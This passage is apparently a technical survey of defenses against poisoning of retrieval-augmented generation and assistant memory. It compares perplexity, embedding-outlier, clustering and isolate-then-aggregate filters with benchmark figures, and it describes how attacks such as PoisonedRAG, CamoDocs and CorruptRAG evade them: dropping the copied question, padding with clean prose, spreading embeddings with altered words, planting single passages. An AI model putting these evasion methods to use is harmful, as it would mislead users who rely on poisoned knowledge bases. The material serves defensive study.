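A screener that works before storage can't use RAGuard's similarity score, because that score requires a question. It can use the two perplexity scores, which by themselves caught 89.3% of poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 70.5% on HotpotQA and 65.0% on MS-MARCO, while flagging under 5% of harmless passages. These are the figures that matter for write-time screening, but they come from a set of comparisons that is inconsistent. RAGuard removes a passage if any test flags it, so adding a test can't reduce false alarms. Yet the version without the second perplexity score flagged 40% of harmless passages on Natural Questions, while full RAGuard flagged 2.8%.

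### The copied question

Kumar and Sahaym suspected that filters like RAGuard mostly detect the target question, which PoisonedRAG's published program copies word for word at the start of every planted passage. They deleted the question from these passages and changed nothing else. The search still fetched 93% of them for their target questions, so retrieval hardly depended on the copied question. But the AUC of their version of RAGuard fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of planted passages it missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

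Their RAGuard is a reconstruction, and even with the question in place it missed more poison than the original, which missed 3.8%. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The simple edit reduced detection far more than rewriting the poison to look natural did. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and human annotators do that rewriting, RAGuard still caught at least 92% of the poison on every collection.

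Mohanty and colleagues got a similar result with their Ingest Guard, which checks the wording and statistics of each new document before storage. When they left the copied question out of the poisoned documents and gave each one a plausible title, all 500 passed.

Copying the target question into the poisoned text has affected much of the published evidence. Of the 21 defense evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, at least eight used poison that contained the target question. Five others used poison with a different giveaway, such as length or repetition. In one of these five, the clean texts all had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so counting words gave an AUC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false positive rate for the threshold they used. Newer attacks, including CamoDocs, do not copy the target question.

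Averaging creates a second weakness. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages with clean prose, and both the GPT-2 threshold and RAGuard's perplexity scores stopped working. Both tests caught everything again when the padding used the same words in shuffled order. The fluent padding had diluted the unusual text, as the 190 normal tokens do in the example above, and splitting a long document in two doesn't prevent that.

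### Outliers among embeddings

Embedding tests measure where a text's embedding lies relative to the others, rather than how the text is worded. The simplest test measures the distance from the average of all clean embeddings. This works for a collection on one subject. But in a company wiki that covers payroll, server maintenance and the canteen menu, the average may lie between the subjects, and a legitimate page about the canteen may be farther from it than a planted page about payroll.

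Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem by measuring how far an entry is from the closest stored entries. A canteen page counts as normal because other canteen pages are nearby, and only isolated entries score high.

An Isolation Forest measures isolation in another way. The algorithm takes a random sample of embeddings, picks one of the numbers in the embedding at random and splits the sample in two at a random value of that number. It keeps splitting until each embedding is alone, then repeats the process with many fresh samples. An unusual embedding tends to end up alone early. The score is

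s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the entry and c is the average to expect for a sample of that size. For 256 embeddings, c is about 10.2. An entry that ends up alone after four splits scores 0.76, while a typical one scores 0.5. Each split uses only one of several hundred numbers, so an entry that is slightly odd in all of them can look normal.

These tests work well against poisoned text that is out of place: gibberish, text on a subject that the collection doesn't cover, or a passage optimized to match many unrelated questions at once. They work poorly against PoisonedRAG, because the search retrieves a planted passage only if it is close to the question, and legitimate answers are close to the question too. If a planted passage and a legitimate one both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the question, their similarity to each other is at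 least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. At 0.95, the minimum rises to about 0.8. So the more closely a planted passage matches the question, the less it can look like an outlier. The exception is a question that no legitimate passage answers, where the planted text may be an outlier, but the first legitimate document on any new subject is an outlier too.

A related test checks the embedding's norm, which is its length when treated as an arrow. Some systems rank passages by the dot product, which multiplies the lengths of the query and passage embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, so an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its embedding longer. Length has no effect on cosine similarity. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested both measures against Phantom, an attack that makes a system refuse any question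 containing a chosen trigger word. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time under the dot product and never under cosine similarity. An operator who switches to cosine similarity removes this advantage and doesn't need the norm test.

Thresholds are a problem for embedding tests too. DRS, one of the defenses that Kumar and Sahaym tested, flags entries that deviate in directions where clean embeddings hardly vary. It takes 0.4 milliseconds per question, compared with 503 for GPT-2 perplexity on the same desktop processor. Kumar and Sahaym set its threshold to flag 1% of clean passages, but it flagged 10.3%.

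### Results across thirteen attacks

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues published the broadest comparison, which covered 13 attacks, seven defenses and five standard question sets. They computed perplexity with Llama 2 and ranked passages by cosine similarity. The table shows attack success rates, which are the share of target questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer or, for the last two attacks, refused to answer.

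| Attack | Planted text | HotpotQA: no defense | Perplexity | Norm | MS-MARCO: no defense | Perplexity | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | The question and a fluent false claim | 81% | 83% | 82% | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | The question and a false claim reworded as ordinary knowledge | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| JamOpt | Text refined by trial and error | 69% | 51% | 68% | 35% | 18% | 34% |
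| AgentPoison | An optimized string and an instruction | 100% | 57% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 99% |

The perplexity test helped against the two optimized attacks but not the two fluent ones. On Natural Questions, neither test lowered any attack's success rate by more than two percentage points. TrustRAG was the only defense in the benchmark whose filter helped consistently, and it compares the fetched passages with one another instead of testing each one alone.

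The thresholds explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues' settings flagged almost no harmless passages, and a test that strict will miss most poison. But a looser threshold doesn't solve the problem, since Cheng and colleagues' whole-text test flagged 70% of harmless passages on Natural Questions and still missed 41% of the poison. Zhang and colleagues blame the collections, whose texts come from many sources and have no common normal level. A few of their detection figures can't be right, because they combine an accuracy of 22% or less with no errors of either kind, so the attack success rates are a better guide.

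Adding correct passages reduced the attack's success more than removing unusual ones. When Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per target question to Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 it fell to 3%. A real collection would probably benefit less, because they put the question at the start of each correct passage, which made the search much more likely to retrieve it than an ordinary document.

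### Why short memories are harder

All these measurements come from document collections. A personal memory gives both kinds of test less to work with.

Perplexity varies more when it is computed from only a few tokens. If tokens varied independently, the random error in the average would shrink with the square root of the length, so a ten-token note would have about 4.5 times the error of a 200-token passage. One rare surname can greatly raise the score. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.1 and the surname has 0.0001, the perplexity is about 20, the same as for the half-passage with ten optimized tokens. Adding an unusual street name, also with a probability of 0.0001, raises it to about 35. People want an assistant to remember names, addresses and phone numbers, so a low threshold would flag many of the most useful notes. RAGuard's method would do even worse on a ten-token note, since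 it would compare two halves of five tokens each.

Perplexity is also more useful when measured on the raw input than on the extracted note, because the assistant's summary of an attacker's optimized gibberish will be fluent. Summarizing probably hurts the attacker too, because it discards the tokens that would have made the entry easy to retrieve.

Embedding tests need enough entries to establish what is normal, and a new user has none. Suppose the store has 40 memories and each embedding has 768 numbers. The memories can vary in at most 39 independent directions, which leaves at least 729 in which they don't vary. Almost any new entry will deviate in some of those, so a test like DRS would flag nearly everything. Pooling many users' memories would provide enough entries, but it would compare each person with an average user and raise privacy problems.

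Novelty is also a poor sign of danger in a memory. The admission system A-MAC counts novelty in an entry's favor, while an outlier test would count it against the entry. Such a test could flag the first note about a user's new beekeeping hobby because it is unlike everything else stored, yet miss a planted note that the user prefers to skip 2FA because it resembles the honest notes about logins and passwords.

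An operator could compare ten-word notes only with other ten-word notes. That would prevent false alarms caused by length alone. But short notes vary so much that the threshold would have to be high, which would let more strange text through.

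## Finding groups of suspiciously similar passages

Outlier tests look for entries that differ from everything around them, but planted passages are often too similar to one another. An attacker has to plant several passages for the same question to outnumber the honest ones in the top-k, and usually generates them all with one LLM, from one prompt and one false claim. Honest passages that match the question come from different writers with different purposes, so they tend to vary more.

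The need to be retrieved also pushes planted passages together. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, show why with a short identity. Suppose n planted passages have the embeddings x₁ to xₙ, whose average is c, and the question has the embedding q. Then

(1/n) Σ ‖xⱼ − q‖² = (1/n) Σ ‖xⱼ − c‖² + ‖c − q‖²

The left side is the passages' average squared distance from the question. The first term on the right measures how widely they spread around their center. The last term can't be negative, so the spread can't exceed the average squared distance from the question. An attacker who moves the passages closer to the question therefore also limits how much they can differ from each other. The same limit applies to legitimate passages near the question, so a filter has to look for passages that are closer together than their closeness to the question would explain.

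### TrustRAG, step by step

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that runs each time a user asks a question, after the search and before the model answers. It never examines passages when they are stored. In the paper's example, an attacker has planted passages claiming that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and a user asks who the company's CEO is.

1. The software fetches the top five passages and embeds them.
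2. An algorithm called K-means splits them into two groups. It starts with two centers, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
3. The software measures how similar the embeddings in a group are. The paper gives a cosine similarity of 0.85 as the threshold, while Jung and colleagues give 0.88 as the default.
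4. It also measures how much wording the passages share, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common in the same order. The threshold is 0.25.
5. It discards a group that is both tight and repetitive. If the wording overlaps little, the group probably contains honest passages, and the software keeps it.
6. The model writes down what it already knows about the question in fewer than 50 words, or states that it doesn't know.
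7. The model compares this note with the remaining passages, drops any that conflict or read like instructions, and answers from whichever source it finds more reliable.

The wording test is needed because K-means always produces two groups, even when every passage is legitimate. In tests without an attack, grouping alone kept only about half of the legitimate passages. Adding the wording test raised that to between 71% and 85%, depending on the collection.

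### Results by number of planted passages

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on PoisonedRAG's passages, using 100 questions from each of three collections. They varied the poison share, which is the number of planted passages per question divided by the five passages that the search returns, so 20% means one planted passage and 100% means five. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell shows the attack success rate in percent without a defense, with the grouping steps alone, and with all of TrustRAG, in that order.

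| Planted passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 / 6 / 2 | 99 / 6 / 4 | 97 / 7 / 5 |
| 4 | 98 / 19 / 1 | 97 / 12 / 4 | 96 / 18 / 8 |
| 3 | 97 / 3 / 1 | 94 / 3 / 7 | 94 / 7 / 7 |
| 2 | 93 / 2 / 1 | 94 / 2 / 5 | 93 / 6 / 7 |
| 1 | 73 / 50 / 9 | 81 / 47 / 18 | 70 / 47 / 11 |

Grouping provides most of the protection when an attacker plants two or more passages. A single planted passage has no others to form a group with, so the attack still succeeds about half the time after grouping. The rest of the protection comes from the model's own knowledge, so it depends on what the model happens to know.

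TrustRAG's accuracy also depends on what the model already knows. With five planted passages per question, TrustRAG answered 83% of the Natural Questions set correctly. Very few of those answers can have come from genuine documents, because nearly all of the five passages retrieved for each question were planted. Llama could answer 70% of these questions, and 75% of those from MS-MARCO, without any documents. A model doesn't know what is in a company's internal wiki, so TrustRAG would have much less to fall back on there.

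TrustRAG works about as well when the planted passages don't contain a copy of the question, a change that badly weakened Kumar and Sahaym's reconstruction of RAGuard. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 1% to 14% of the time when the passages contained the question and 1% to 11% when they didn't. Removing the question makes little difference because grouping detects the resemblance among the false claims themselves.

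Grouping works less well when the planted passages resemble one another less. Zhou and colleagues also generated planted passages with prompts that called for different styles and lines of reasoning. On HotpotQA, with five planted per question, the poison share after grouping was still 50%, compared with zero for the ordinary poison, and attack success rose from 4% to 18%. On Natural Questions, the varied passages were retrieved less often, taking only 29% of the retrieved places, down from 96%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly beat both stages of TrustRAG, because the later steps stop varied passages that get past the grouping, while only passages that closely resemble one another mislead the model, and grouping removes those. However, the 18% on HotpotQA shows that some attacks with varied passages still succeed despite the later steps.

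### RAGDefender: grouping without extra model calls

TrustRAG calls the model three times per question and takes roughly twice as long as ordinary RAG. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, November 2025) presented RAGDefender, which also filters retrieved passages but makes no additional model calls. It first estimates how many of the passages are planted, then identifies which ones.

For questions that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender splits the passages into two groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. It then picks five prominent words from the retrieved set and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half do, it treats the larger group as planted. Otherwise, it treats the smaller group as planted. For questions that require several passages, it counts those whose similarity to the others is above the typical level for the set.

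If the estimate is N, RAGDefender takes the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages. For each passage, it adds up the squared similarities of those pairs that include it, then removes the N passages with the highest totals. For an estimate of four planted passages, it would take six pairs, the number that four passages can form.

RAGDefender reduced attack success against Google's Gemini from 0.89 to 0.02 on Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every honest one. Attack success was 0.69 with RobustRAG, which has the model read each passage separately. RAGDefender took about 0.8 seconds per question and needed no graphics processor. But the result depends on the rest of the system. When Kim and colleagues built RAGDefender into BlendedRAG, another RAG design, and planted six passages for every honest one, average attack success across three collections fell from 0.90 to 0.62.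 On MS-MARCO it fell only from 0.87 to 0.78.

The method also reduced the success of attackers who knew about it. When the attacker minimized the similarity among the planted passages, success on MS-MARCO fell from 0.97 to 0.15. Success was 0.12 when the attacker replaced words with synonyms and 0.08 when the attacker paraphrased.

On single-passage questions, RAGDefender removes at least one passage even when nobody has attacked, a drawback these tests don't measure. Each of its two groups always has at least one member, so its estimate of the number of planted passages is never zero. If five legitimate passages on one subject share most of their prominent words, as good search results often do, the formula treats the larger group as planted and the filter discards three or four of the five.

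### CamoDocs: passages that keep their distance

CamoDocs, published in August 2026, is an attack designed to defeat grouping. Its planted passages leave out the question, surround the false claim with harmless text on the same subject, and contain altered words that push their embeddings apart. The attacker needs no access to the victim's model or search encoder, because passages whose embeddings are spread apart in one encoder tend to be spread apart in others.

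Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question and tested 1,000 questions from each collection, ten times as many as Zhou and colleagues used. They compared CamoDocs with PoisonedRAG under seven defenses. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Defense | HotpotQA: PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs | Natural Questions: PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs | MS-MARCO: PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
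|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing passages that contain the question | 7.6 | 75.2 | 7.1 | 40.4 | 11.8 | 27.7 |
| One answer per passage, then a vote | 55.1 | 59.2 | 51.1 | 21.8 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| RobustRAG | 52.9 | 53.1 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 45.6 | 20.4 |
| Isolation Forest | 61.6 | 76.1 | 64.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 | 24.5 |
| LLM judge on each passage | 60.0 | 71.2 | 58.4 | 35.7 | 58.7 | 29.1 |
| Re-ranking by a second model | 61.7 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 47.3 | 63.6 | 35.0 |
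| TrustRAG | 8.2 | 29.1 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Average | 43.9 | 60.8 | 41.9 | 31.6 | 42.9 | 24.7 |

The simplest defense searches each passage for a close match to the user's question. It worked well against the older attack, PoisonedRAG, cutting its success rate to between 7% and 12% with little loss of accuracy when there was no attack. It could not detect CamoDocs passages because they contain no such match.

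CamoDocs is a much stronger attack than PoisonedRAG only on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO its average is lower, as expected from the identity, because passages are harder to retrieve when they don't contain the question. Against TrustRAG, success rose from 8.2% to 29.1% on HotpotQA, but by only about three percentage points on the other two collections.

HotpotQA was also an extreme test. Before any filtering, 94% of the retrieved passages were planted, so most questions had no genuine passage in the top five. The Isolation Forest did poorly because it always removed the two most unusual of the five passages, and when most of the passages are planted, a genuine one is the one that looks unusual.

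Among newer models tested on HotpotQA with TrustRAG in place, CamoDocs succeeded 23.9% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini but only 8.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The grouping step was the same for both, so the difference probably comes from the later steps, in which the model weighs the passages against its own knowledge.

Jung and colleagues added the attack's properties one at a time to find out which of them defeats TrustRAG, again with Llama on HotpotQA:

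| Planted passages | Attack success |
|---|---|
| False claims in ordinary prose, without the question | 8.7% |
| With harmless text added | 10.4% |
| With both texts cut into shorter pieces | 11.5% |
| With words altered to spread the embeddings | 28.7% |
| With the alterations limited to less jarring words | 29.1% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from spreading the embeddings. Altering the same number of words at random gave 16.3%, so the attacker has to choose changes that spread the embeddings.

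The altered words produce stretches of near-nonsense, such as a music album described in terms of computer software, and the passages' average perplexity under GPT-2 is about 400. Jung and colleagues report that a perplexity filter failed to stop these passages, but they set its threshold at the highest value found among honest passages, a log-perplexity of 9.93, or a perplexity of about 20,500. That filter would have passed almost anything. A threshold at the 99th percentile of honest passages would be a fairer test. Comparing the two halves of each passage would be too, because the altered text comes first and the fluent false claim second. An attacker who escapes the grouping test by choosing odd words may therefore become easier to catch with the statistical tests that PoisonedRAG evades, and those tests can run before storage.

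Attackers can evade grouping more simply by planting fewer passages. CorruptRAG, one of thirteen attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared, uses a single passage per question. It succeeded 30% of the time against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, slightly more often than CamoDocs. When Jung and colleagues planted ten CorruptRAG passages instead of one, success fell to 8.3%. CamoDocs also became less successful with more passages, falling from 29.1% with ten per question to 19% with 25. Grouping therefore still helps against attackers who know about it, because it removes the advantage of planting many passages. But CorruptRAG copies the question into its passage, and question matching cut its success rate to 5.5%, so an operator would want both checks.

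### Detection or deletion

A filter can achieve a low attack success rate either by recognizing planted passages or by deleting so many passages that few planted ones survive. The two look the same in a test if the model can answer the questions from memory.

To separate them, Jung and colleagues used NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned about in training. They ran TrustRAG on 1,157 of these questions and compared the results with HotpotQA, using Llama for both:

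| Collection | Setting | Retrieved passages removed | Correct answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | No defense, no attack | 0% | 29.13% | |
| NeoQA | No documents at all | 100% | 3.28% | |
| NeoQA | TrustRAG, no attack | 91.48% | 5.79% | |
| NeoQA | TrustRAG, CamoDocs | 55.19% | 9.08% | 23.25% |
| HotpotQA | No defense, no attack | 0% | 49.10% | |
| HotpotQA | No documents at all | 100% | 37.20% | |
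| HotpotQA | TrustRAG, no attack | 12.78% | 43.70% | |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG, CamoDocs | 25.54% | 33.80% | 29.10% |

On NeoQA, with no attacker present, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved articles, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%, close to the model's accuracy with no documents. When the search results included planted articles, TrustRAG removed a smaller share and the system answered more questions correctly. By TrustRAG's measure, the honest articles looked more like a coordinated attack than the planted ones.

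Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Jung and colleagues tried ten similarity thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99, and accuracy without an attack never rose above 12.62%. Even at 0.99, TrustRAG removed 64% of the articles. Either the encoder gives many of these articles nearly identical embeddings or another part of the procedure does much of the deleting, and the published figures don't show which. Replacing K-means with DBSCAN, an algorithm that can leave passages ungrouped, made the filter remove too few passages. On HotpotQA, DBSCAN left at least 95% of the passages ungrouped, and CamoDocs succeeded 37% to 39% of the time.

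NeoQA is an unusually hard case. Its 1,440 articles cover only 12 storylines, about 120 articles each, and an LLM generated the events they report. Articles about the same storyline must share names and facts, and machine-written ones probably share phrasing as well. Zhou and colleagues measured a less severe form of the same problem on the three standard collections, where grouping removed 15% to 29% of the honest passages when there was no attack.

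The grouping stage also detected poison in the same measurements. When two or more planted passages from PoisonedRAG were present, it found them with F1 scores between 72% and 99%. In one test on Natural Questions, it cut the share of poisoned passages from 96% to 1%. TrustRAG's low attack success rates therefore reflect detection when the poison is repetitive and the honest passages are varied, but deletion when the honest passages are also alike.

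Many collections contain legitimate passages that are similar. Dozens of newspapers may print the same agency report word for word, a company may keep four versions of its travel policy, and email replies quote earlier messages. A filter that discards groups of very similar passages would remove every copy of such a text, which may well contain the answer to a user's question.

A gentler option would be to keep one copy from each group. An honest report would survive, and five planted passages would shrink to one and lose their majority. This achieves little by itself, since a single planted passage succeeded at least 70% of the time without a defense (last row of the TrustRAG table). Removing duplicates stops repetition from counting as evidence, but the remaining copy still needs a separate check.

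### Moving the test before storage

TrustRAG and RAGDefender both rely on the user's question to narrow millions of passages down to a handful, where a group of suspiciously similar passages stands out. A write-time check has no question to use, so it needs another way to decide which passages to compare.

Before any search, the filter in *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu et al., 2025) embeds every document in the collection, clusters them with K-means, and flags those very close to the center of their cluster. An LLM then lists each document's entities, main point and relationships, and compares them with those of ten documents the researchers had checked by hand. The filter removes a document only if both tests flag it, which should protect honest near-duplicates better than TrustRAG does. When a question is asked, a further check looks for conflicts with the question, the other passages and the model's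 knowledge.

The complete system performed about as well as TrustRAG. With five planted passages per question on HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 2.7% for TrustRAG. With Llama, however, they succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for TrustRAG. Most of the protection came from the question-time check. With Mistral on HotpotQA, removing the pre-search filter raised attack success from 8% to 25%, while removing the question-time check raised it to 56%. The 56% figure is the closest available measure of how well the pre-search filter works alone, but it is unreliable because Si and colleagues also report 68% accuracy for the same run. The two figures can't both be right if a successful attack means a wrong answer.

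The pre-search filter may also fail as a write-time screen. If K-means divided 2.7 million passages into 1,000 clusters, each would hold about 2,700 on average. Five planted passages would hardly move a cluster's center, so the documents nearest the center would mostly be typical legitimate ones. The LLM step would be slow, taking about a day to process MS-MARCO's 8.8 million passages at 100 documents a second. Si and colleagues report runtimes of around a minute per batch, so they presumably applied it to far fewer documents. Their published prompt has the model judge how a document bears on the user's question, which isn't known when the document is stored.

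Comparing each candidate entry only with its nearest stored neighbors would take less computation. The database already supports this search, and Mem0 runs one for every candidate fact. The screener would measure similarity and shared wording as TrustRAG does, then look up where the matching entries came from and when they arrived. Six passages that make the same unusual claim, all from accounts created that week, would be a reason to hold the new entry, whereas six near-copies of a news agency report from established newspapers would be ordinary.

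TrustRAG and RAGDefender filter search results, and SeCon-RAG clusters a whole collection, so none of their figures measures how well this neighbor check would work. The check would predictably miss the first few planted passages, because the first has no similar planted passage in the store when it arrives and the second has only one. By the time a group is detectable, several of its passages are already stored, so the screener would need to be able to quarantine them when a later arrival makes them suspicious. A patient attacker could also spread the passages over months and across several accounts, and CamoDocs shows that their embeddings can be spread out too.

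Looking for groups of similar passages helps even less with personal memory. An agent such as HERMES always loads every entry, so an attacker's entries don't need to outnumber the honest ones. Software such as Mem0, which merges similar notes, would combine five planted notes into one before any group could form. The groups that do appear are likely to come from honest use, because people repeat themselves. A user who asks for metric units in five different conversations produces five nearly identical candidates, and each repetition is further evidence that the preference is real.

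## Reading entries separately and comparing the results

TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for planted text by comparing passages with one another. Other defenses instead have the model answer the question once from each passage alone, then combine the answers or discard the ones that disagree with the rest.

When a model receives ten passages in one prompt, each passage affects how it interprets the others. For example, a planted passage could contain the claim that every page naming Mount Everest as the highest mountain is out of date, and the model might then discount nine accurate passages. If the model reads each passage in a separate call, the claim can spoil only one of the ten answers. Giving the combined prompt to a panel of several models doesn't provide this protection, because every model reads the planted claim.

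### RobustRAG

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call their approach isolate-then-aggregate. Their system, RobustRAG, retrieves ten passages by default and reads each one separately, although it can also read them in small groups. A simple vote can combine multiple-choice answers, but it fails on free text, where "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer, so Xiang and colleagues designed two other ways to combine answers.

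The keyword method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. The software drops the "don't know" replies and counts the rest. Call that number n.
3. It extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing.
4. It keeps every word whose count is at least μ = min(α × n, β).
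5. The model answers the question again from the kept words alone. It receives them in alphabetical order, without the passages or the counts.

For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. The α term lowers the threshold when few passages contain an answer, so that the software doesn't discard every word.

The decoding method combines the passages one token at a time. The model reads each passage separately and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a margin η, the software uses that token. Otherwise it uses the token the model would choose with no passages. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If eight honest passages each give "Everest" a probability of 0.9, its total is 7.2, while two planted passages can raise "Fuji" to 2.8 at most,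 even if all the leftover probability from the honest passages goes to it. The method needs access to token probabilities. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because each token would have required separate API calls.

### Ten passages, with two or six planted

Suppose the question is "Which mountain is the highest?" and every planted passage names Mount Fuji. The table uses α = 0.3, a value Xiang and colleagues tried in an additional experiment, and leaves out the word "mount", which every answer contains.

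| Passages | Answers with "Everest" | Answers with "Fuji" | Threshold | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 honest, 2 planted | 8 | 2 | 3 | Everest |
| 4 honest, 6 planted | 4 | 6 | 3 | Everest, Fuji |
| 3 honest, 2 planted, 5 without an answer | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | Everest, Fuji |

With two planted passages, "Fuji" never reaches the model's final prompt, whatever else those passages contain, but with six, both names do. The prompt doesn't show which name had more support, so the model has to choose between them based on its training, whereas a plain vote would pick Fuji.

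The default setting is weaker. With α = 0.2 and ten answers, the threshold is 2, so two planted passages can get any word through. An operator can raise both parameters to increase the threshold, which must be above t to keep out a word that t planted passages repeat. But the right answer is also filtered out if the threshold exceeds the number of honest passages that give it, which is at most 10 − t. Both conditions can be met only if t is 4 or less, so a majority of the answers must be honest.

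The last row of the table shows that a majority of honest passages isn't enough, because irrelevant passages add no votes for the right answer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, retrieved web results for three standard question sets and found that only 19% to 31% of the documents contained the right answer word for word. At the upper end of that range, about three of ten passages would contain the right answer, and an attacker would need only three passages to match them.

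### What the certificate covers

Most papers on defenses in this field report how often particular attacks failed. RobustRAG also provides a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given size could have succeeded on a given test question.

For the keyword method, the procedure starts from the honest passages that would remain after the attacker's passages pushed out the lowest-ranked ones. Some words have such high counts that the software will always keep them, and others have such low counts that the attacker can't get them over the threshold. The attacker can only affect whether the words in between are kept. The procedure runs the model on every possible combination of those words and certifies the question if the right answer appears in every response. If there are more than 15 of them, it counts the question as uncertified. Certification holds for any wording of the planted passages,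 even if the attacker knows the whole system, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the limit.

Xiang and colleagues reported these figures for Llama-2-7B, with one planted passage among ten:

| Question set | Method | Accuracy without a defense, no attack | Accuracy with RobustRAG, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
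| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Decoding | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |

The best certified result on short answers was 38%, for the keyword method on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, which answered 71% correctly when there was no attack. These are 2024 results from small models on 100 questions per set, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between the last two columns. Accuracy on free-text answers falls by about half when it must be guaranteed against every possible attack. Under two actual attacks, Llama with the keyword method answered 64% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, so its accuracy under the best possible attack lies between 34% and 64%.

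The guarantee weakens as more passages are planted. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral's certified accuracy was above 50% with three planted passages among ten, but with five it is zero by construction. Jung and colleagues' successful attacks on RobustRAG with HotpotQA don't contradict the guarantee, because most of the retrieved passages were planted.

The certificate also doesn't cover individual answers in live use, since the procedure requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages. It assumes that the attacker can add passages but can't alter honest ones. When Xiang and colleagues allowed the attacker to replace one honest passage, certified accuracy for Mistral with keywords fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA. This stronger attack is more realistic for assistant memory, where software such as Mem0 can delete true entries.

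RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as ordinary RAG. It also can't answer a question that needs a fact from each of two passages unless both are in the same group. Larger groups help, but splitting ten passages into groups of three leaves four votes, and a single planted passage can control one of them.

### ReliabilityRAG: ranking and contradictions

RobustRAG treats all passages equally and reduces each answer to a few words, and Shen and colleagues change both. They assume that an attacker finds it harder to reach the top of a search ranking than the bottom, which is true of web search after two decades of work against spam.

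ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each document alone and drops the "don't know" replies. A second, smaller model, trained to detect contradictions between statements, then checks every pair of answers. The software looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents. The main model then answers from the full text of the documents in that set. With up to 20 documents, the software can check every possible set in milliseconds.

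In the Everest case with two planted passages, the eight honest ones form the largest set. With six planted passages that agree with one another, those six form the largest set, and the filter removes every honest document before the model answers. A method that selects a consistent majority therefore helps the attacker once more than half the passages are planted and agree.

The proof for ReliabilityRAG is looser than RobustRAG's. If the contradiction checker never erred, the method would select exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half were planted. If the checker sometimes errs, the theorem allows at most one planted document in five, and the chance of selecting a planted document becomes negligible only as the number of documents grows. In simulations with an imperfect checker, the method kept working with up to about three planted documents in ten. Both the proof and the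 simulations assume that the checker's errors are independent. In practice the errors would probably be correlated, because an attacker who finds one wording that the checker misses can reuse it in every planted document.

The practical results are better than RobustRAG's, especially for long answers. These figures are for GPT-4o-mini when one of ten documents contains a planted instruction. The Natural Questions columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the biography columns give an LLM judge's score out of 100.

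| System | Natural Questions: no attack | Planted document ranked 1st | Ranked 10th | Biographies: no attack | Ranked 1st | Ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

A version for 50 documents draws 20 random pairs, favoring high ranks, and compares the answers each pair produces. The top document has about 10% of the total weight, so if it is the planted one, Shen and colleagues calculate a roughly 98% chance that most of the pairs will exclude it. Yet in their test on RealtimeQA with Mistral, a planted document was in the final selection for 61% of questions when ranked first, compared with 0.8% when ranked last. They point out that removing irrelevant documents increases the planted one's share of the weight.

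The method therefore depends on how well the documents are ranked. A company's knowledge base usually ranks documents by similarity to the question, and an attacker can raise a planted document's similarity. Shen and colleagues reordered the Google results by relevance, then placed the planted document at a chosen rank, so their experiments didn't test whether an attacker could have reached that rank. An operator with reliable records of who wrote each document could rank by source instead.

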